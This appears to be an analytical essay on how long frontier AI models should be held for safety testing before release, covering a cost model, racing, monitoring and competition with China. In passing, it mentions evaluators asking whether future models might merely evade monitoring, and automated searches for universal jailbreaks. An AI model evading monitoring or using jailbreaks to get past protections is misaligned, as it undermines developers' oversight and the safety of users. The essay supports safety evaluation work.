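A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI model. Suppose that releasing a model today would cause an expected loss of R dollars, counting all the harm it might do weighted by how likely each harm is. Each day, testers find problems and engineers fix them, which removes a constant share of the remaining loss. After T days the remaining loss is R·exp(−kT), where k measures how quickly the testing works. Each day of waiting also costs c dollars, so the total cost is

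R·exp(−kT) + cT.

Another day is worth waiting as long as it removes more expected loss than it costs. A day removes about kR·exp(−kT), so the best moment to stop is when kR·exp(−kT) = c. Solving for T gives

T = ln(kR/c)/k,

provided that kR is larger than c. If it isn't, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best T is zero.

The table uses c = $20 million. With k = 0.1, testing removes about 10% of the remaining loss each day and halves it in a week.

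| Case | R | k | Best wait | Loss remaining | Total cost at best wait | Total cost after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | 0.1 | 16 days | $200 million | $522 million | $650 million |
| Ten times the danger | $10 billion | 0.1 | 39 days | $200 million | $982 million | $1.1 billion |
| Same danger, weak tests | $10 billion | 0.002 | 0 days | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10.02 billion |

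If the model were ten times as dangerous, the best length of testing would be only 23 days longer, because each extra week of testing halves the remaining danger. A standard 30-day hold is two weeks too long for the original model and nine days too short for the more dangerous one, but in both cases it is much better than no testing.

In the last row, the danger is as large as in the row above, but waiting isn't worthwhile because a day of testing removes only 0.2% of the expected loss. Waiting is worthwhile only when the tests find problems and someone fixes them. One real example is METR's question of whether the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol will behave better or merely evade monitoring. Answering it takes deep access to a company's internal systems, so another month of testing through an API would add little.

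A model can have a best wait of zero and still be unsafe to release. The formula only compares release dates, and a model with an expected loss of $10 billion may not be worth releasing on any date. In that case, the developer needs better tests or stronger protections, or it should withhold the model.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time from the summer 2026 pauses to put serious preventative controls in place. He said these still seemed to be missing. He also wanted the pace to be "predictable" and "verifiable" across the industry.

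The formula simplifies a good deal. Testers tend to find the easy problems first, so k probably falls over time, and the last days of a long wait achieve less than the formula implies. A clean result may justify more confidence in a model, but it does not make the model safer. Nobody knows R to within a factor of ten for the worst harms. The people who bear the harm are also often not the ones who lose out from the delay.

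Suppose the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while society bears the rest. In the starting case, the developer's own R is $100 million, so its kR is $10 million. That is less than the $20 million that a day costs, so the developer's best wait is zero, while society's is 16 days. Rules and liability can narrow that gap by making the developer responsible for more of the harm.

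### Racing and safety

The most important thing the formula leaves out is how rivals react. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, lost customers may double the cost of each day of waiting to $40 million. The best wait in the starting case would then fall from 16 days to 9. The competitor faces the same pressure, and both may end up testing for less time than either would like.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the best-known formal study of this problem. It models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Effort spent on safety slows a team down, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, because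 a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to neglect safety.

Their model assumes that the winner takes everything, but several AI companies now earn large revenues at once, so a company can survive the setback of coming second for a month. The assumption would become more realistic if the first company to automate its own research could keep its lead permanently.

A rule that binds all developers can lengthen the best wait. Suppose half of the $20 million that a day's delay costs a company is business that moves to a competitor. That half isn't a loss to society, and no developer loses it if all must wait equally long. The cost then falls to $10 million a day, and the best wait rises to 23 days.

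Amodei argues that companies also compete to be safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is plausible for practices that are visible to recruits and easy to adopt, but less so for a month's delay. He offers no independent evidence, and he acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

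Events in the summer of 2026 tested both ideas on a small scale. OpenAI had slowed work on Astra. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI went ahead with its slowdown anyway, so pressure from a rival does not always prevent one. Anthropic delayed its own next model in November, but it is unclear how much OpenAI's example influenced that decision.

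Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, arguing that waiting helps less careful rivals. That argument can be right, but only if many customers switch. In the starting case, 16 days of testing cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $200 million and cost $322 million, a net gain of $478 million. If a careless competitor's model would do $3 billion of expected harm when serving all the same customers, each 1% of customers who switch adds $28 million of harm. Waiting is then worthwhile unless more than about 17% of customers leave because of the 16-day delay. That threshold would be lower with a more dangerous competitor or a longer wait. A developer that uses this argument should at least estimate how many customers it would lose.

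### Starting before the model is finished

The most direct way to cut the delay is to do some of the testing while training continues. Suppose an outside evaluation takes 20 working days, and the first 14 are spent building tests, connecting tools and looking for weak points in an early version of the model. Only the last six days require the finished model, so starting three weeks early cuts the delay from 20 working days to six. The Frontier Model Forum says early results also help a developer plan its protections and can reduce the total amount of testing.

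Small preparations also save time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a setup guide for outside testers, so it did not have to work out how to connect the model to OpenAI's coding software.

Testing an early version of a model fails when that version differs from the final one. Some tests are not very informative before the model's later training, and safety training can change how the model behaves. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test unfinished versions and then release a different one. OpenAI answered that the tested versions were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders could check this if they had time to repeat the most important tests on the finished model.

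Protections change last, and a developer may still be repairing them days before launch, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5. It would be sensible for developers to freeze the final version a week before release and reserve that week for testing. If a large repair is then needed, the week should start again.

### Reusing evidence

Developers release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones. Testing each from the beginning would waste testers' time and needlessly delay useful products. The Forum often considers its quickest method, the relative assessment, sufficient for models that improve only a little. A new model can pass if it is less capable than one that was safe without protections, or if it is about as capable as a protected model and will have similar protections.

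The second route needs care because a refusal that works in one model may not work in another. A filter outside the model is easier to reuse, but testers still need to attack the new combination of filter and model.

Small increases can still add up. If the danger rises 8% with each release, it more than doubles over ten releases, and testers who compare each model only with its immediate predecessor may not notice. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that was fully evaluated. If it repeats the full evaluation whenever the gap exceeds 25%, the third release triggers one. This stops working once models score so close to the benchmark's maximum that it can no longer measure the gap.

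The same idea can make the slowest studies practical. The Forum suggests running large simulations, such as laboratory trials with novices, periodically instead of for every model, and applying the results to models of similar ability. An eight-week trial then doesn't delay any particular release. But its results go out of date quickly. Developers have released several generations of models since the novice trial of mid-2025.

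Evaluators can also reuse a company's written answers. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol drew on updated answers to a questionnaire that OpenAI had completed for METR's earlier study of risks inside AI companies. Updating answers is much quicker than writing them again, though the evaluator has to trust the company to mention everything that changed.

### Automated tests, more testers and more computing power

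A developer can also make each day of testing more effective. In the starting case, doubling k to 0.2 cuts the best wait from 16 days to about 12 and halves the remaining loss. The developer then releases a safer model sooner. When tests are very weak, improving them can lengthen the best wait instead. In the last row of the table, doubling k from 0.002 to 0.004 raises it from zero to 173 days, because testing now reduces the loss enough to justify a delay.

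Automation is the obvious way to raise k. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's protections for many different requests. That is about 80 years of work for one chip, or three days for 10,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the search cost $1.4 million, which is less than the cost of two hours of delay at $20 million a day. When computers can do the work, paying for more of them is clearly better than waiting.

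But some steps can't go faster. Cells in a laboratory grow at their own pace, and it takes weeks to find out whether novices can learn a technique. Experts have to read long records and decide what a strange result means. Automated testers can also share the blind spots of the model they test, especially when a company uses one of its models to examine the next, and running them faster won't reveal the problems they miss.

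The Financial Times report described another shortcut. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had run the expensive version of its biological tests only on older, less capable models. In that version, specialists train a model further on dangerous material. An automated test of the newer models would have been quick, but it would not have measured the same thing.

Extra staff also shorten an evaluation only up to a point. Suppose a 20-day evaluation consists of 15 days of work that testers can divide among themselves and five days of work that must happen in order, such as setting up, checking the final version and writing the report. Four times as many testers would finish in just under nine days, and ten times as many in six and a half. The evaluation could never take less than five days, however many testers worked on it. Skilled testers are also scarce, and a new team needs time to learn how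 a particular company's systems work.

The cheapest improvement may be to give each outside testing team enough capacity of its own. Teams still share rate-limited connections, and one that reaches its usage cap on the second day of a week-long window spends much of the remaining time waiting. Separate capacity would cost a leading developer very little compared with a day's delay, and it could add several useful days of testing without moving the launch date.

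### Monitoring after release

A developer can release a model before finishing its tests and monitor it in use. OpenAI continues automated attacks on GPT-5.6 while customers use the model. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. The Forum describes a similar approach for new models. The developer installs protections strong enough for the worst plausible test result, then completes the detailed tests during a limited release. This is often a good trade-off, because customers get most of the model immediately and the stricter filters are needed for only a few weeks.

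Monitoring works best for harm that builds up gradually. Suppose $800 million of the $1 billion expected loss in the starting case comes from fraud and small intrusions that grow until someone notices, and $200 million comes from a sudden catastrophe. If good monitoring cuts the gradual part by 90%, the total falls to $280 million and the best wait drops from 16 days to about three. If the whole $1 billion came from a sudden catastrophe, monitoring would change nothing and the developer should still wait 16 days. The Forum likewise says that being able to change or withdraw a model helps mainly with risks that escalate continuously, and much less with severe harm that comes without warning.

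Monitoring also requires the developer to keep control of the model, which rules out open models. Samaa TV reported that Sam Altman cited this lack of control when he delayed an open model for more safety tests. Open models therefore need their full check before release, even though their developers face the same commercial pressure as other developers.

Closed models have a milder version of the problem. Thieves may steal the weights, and users can keep the text a model has already given them. If a developer discovers after a week that its model explained how to make a pathogen, it can block further requests for the instructions but can't take them back from people who already have them.

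### Releasing early and learning

The best argument for releasing models early is that some mistakes appear only in use. Customers use models in far more varied ways than any test covers, and defenders can't prepare for abilities they have never seen. The Forum notes that developers can learn about capabilities, risks and how well protections work by observing earlier models in use. It adds that developers who raise capabilities in small, planned steps face fewer surprises. Frequent small releases also make it easier to reuse evidence.

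Karnofsky applies the same approach to rules when he advises adopting rough safety practices early and continuing to revise them. He doesn't recommend releasing dangerous models to see what happens. One of his reasons for acting early is that many of the important questions may be unanswerable until models that clearly pose the risks exist, and by then the risks may already be serious.

He compares the companies' safety policies to a first version of a product, which its makers test and improve. He thinks critics should complain less that the policies lack rigour and ask more about how often companies revise them and whether companies settle the questions the policies leave open. When he wrote in December 2024, companies had published few revisions.

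Karnofsky suggests that governments pass laws that require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He also suggests institutes that can hire qualified staff but have limited powers at first, since a legislature finds it hard to take back powers it has granted. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

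His approach suits safety checks. A developer that starts with a rough two-week test and records what it misses will learn more than one that spends two years designing a perfect test. But revision improves checks only if companies use what they learn to strengthen them. A company under pressure can also present a weaker rule as an improvement, so outsiders need to see the reasons for a change to judge whether it is one.

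The argument for releasing models to learn from their failures weakens as the possible harm grows. A company can learn from a thousand rude answers, and perhaps from a thousand small frauds, but it can't plan to learn from a pandemic. A reasonable compromise is to release abilities early when failures would be small and reversible, and to hold back those whose first failure could be a disaster until testers have examined them properly.

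### Competition with China

Some opponents of stricter checks argue that the country most willing to slow down will lose the AI race. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and has cited the risk that China will close the gap as a reason for lighter ones. If China gained the lead, its developers would decide how carefully the world's most powerful models are built, and American checks would not apply to them.

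Holding finished models for safety checks uses up much less of a country's lead if developers can keep training new models in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. If American developers held every finished model for 30 days but kept training its successors, each release would be 30 days late, however many models followed, and the hold would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. If they couldn't start on the next model until the hold ended, the delays would accumulate. With four models a year, they would lose about 120 days, which is between a third and two thirds of the lead.

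In August, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that whether regulation slows an industry depends on what the rules contain, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, Fortune (2026) reported. That answers the charge that he is protecting his own company, but if rules slow the leaders and exempt those behind them, the followers catch up and the leaders have less time to spare for the next check.

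He wants to address competition from China by lengthening the American lead. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The National reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills to strengthen controls on chips and chip-making equipment. With a longer lead, American companies would have time to test more carefully.

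Export controls would give developers time, but nothing obliges them to spend it on safety. A company with a 12-month lead can use it to run longer tests or to get further ahead. Export controls should therefore accompany a requirement to test, and cannot replace one. The controls could also make China less willing to cooperate. Amodei wants the United States to seek international coordination with China on AI safety while keeping the controls in place, and he has welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline with China. It is unclear whether China will agree to slow down while the United States restricts its access to chips.

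Chinese attitudes to a slowdown are less uniform than the argument usually assumes. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, describes official opposition, but also technology and policy communities that are sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it, much as in the United States. Each side doubts that the other would keep to an agreement, and neither could currently check compliance easily. The signatories of a letter that Fortune covered in July 2026 wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.
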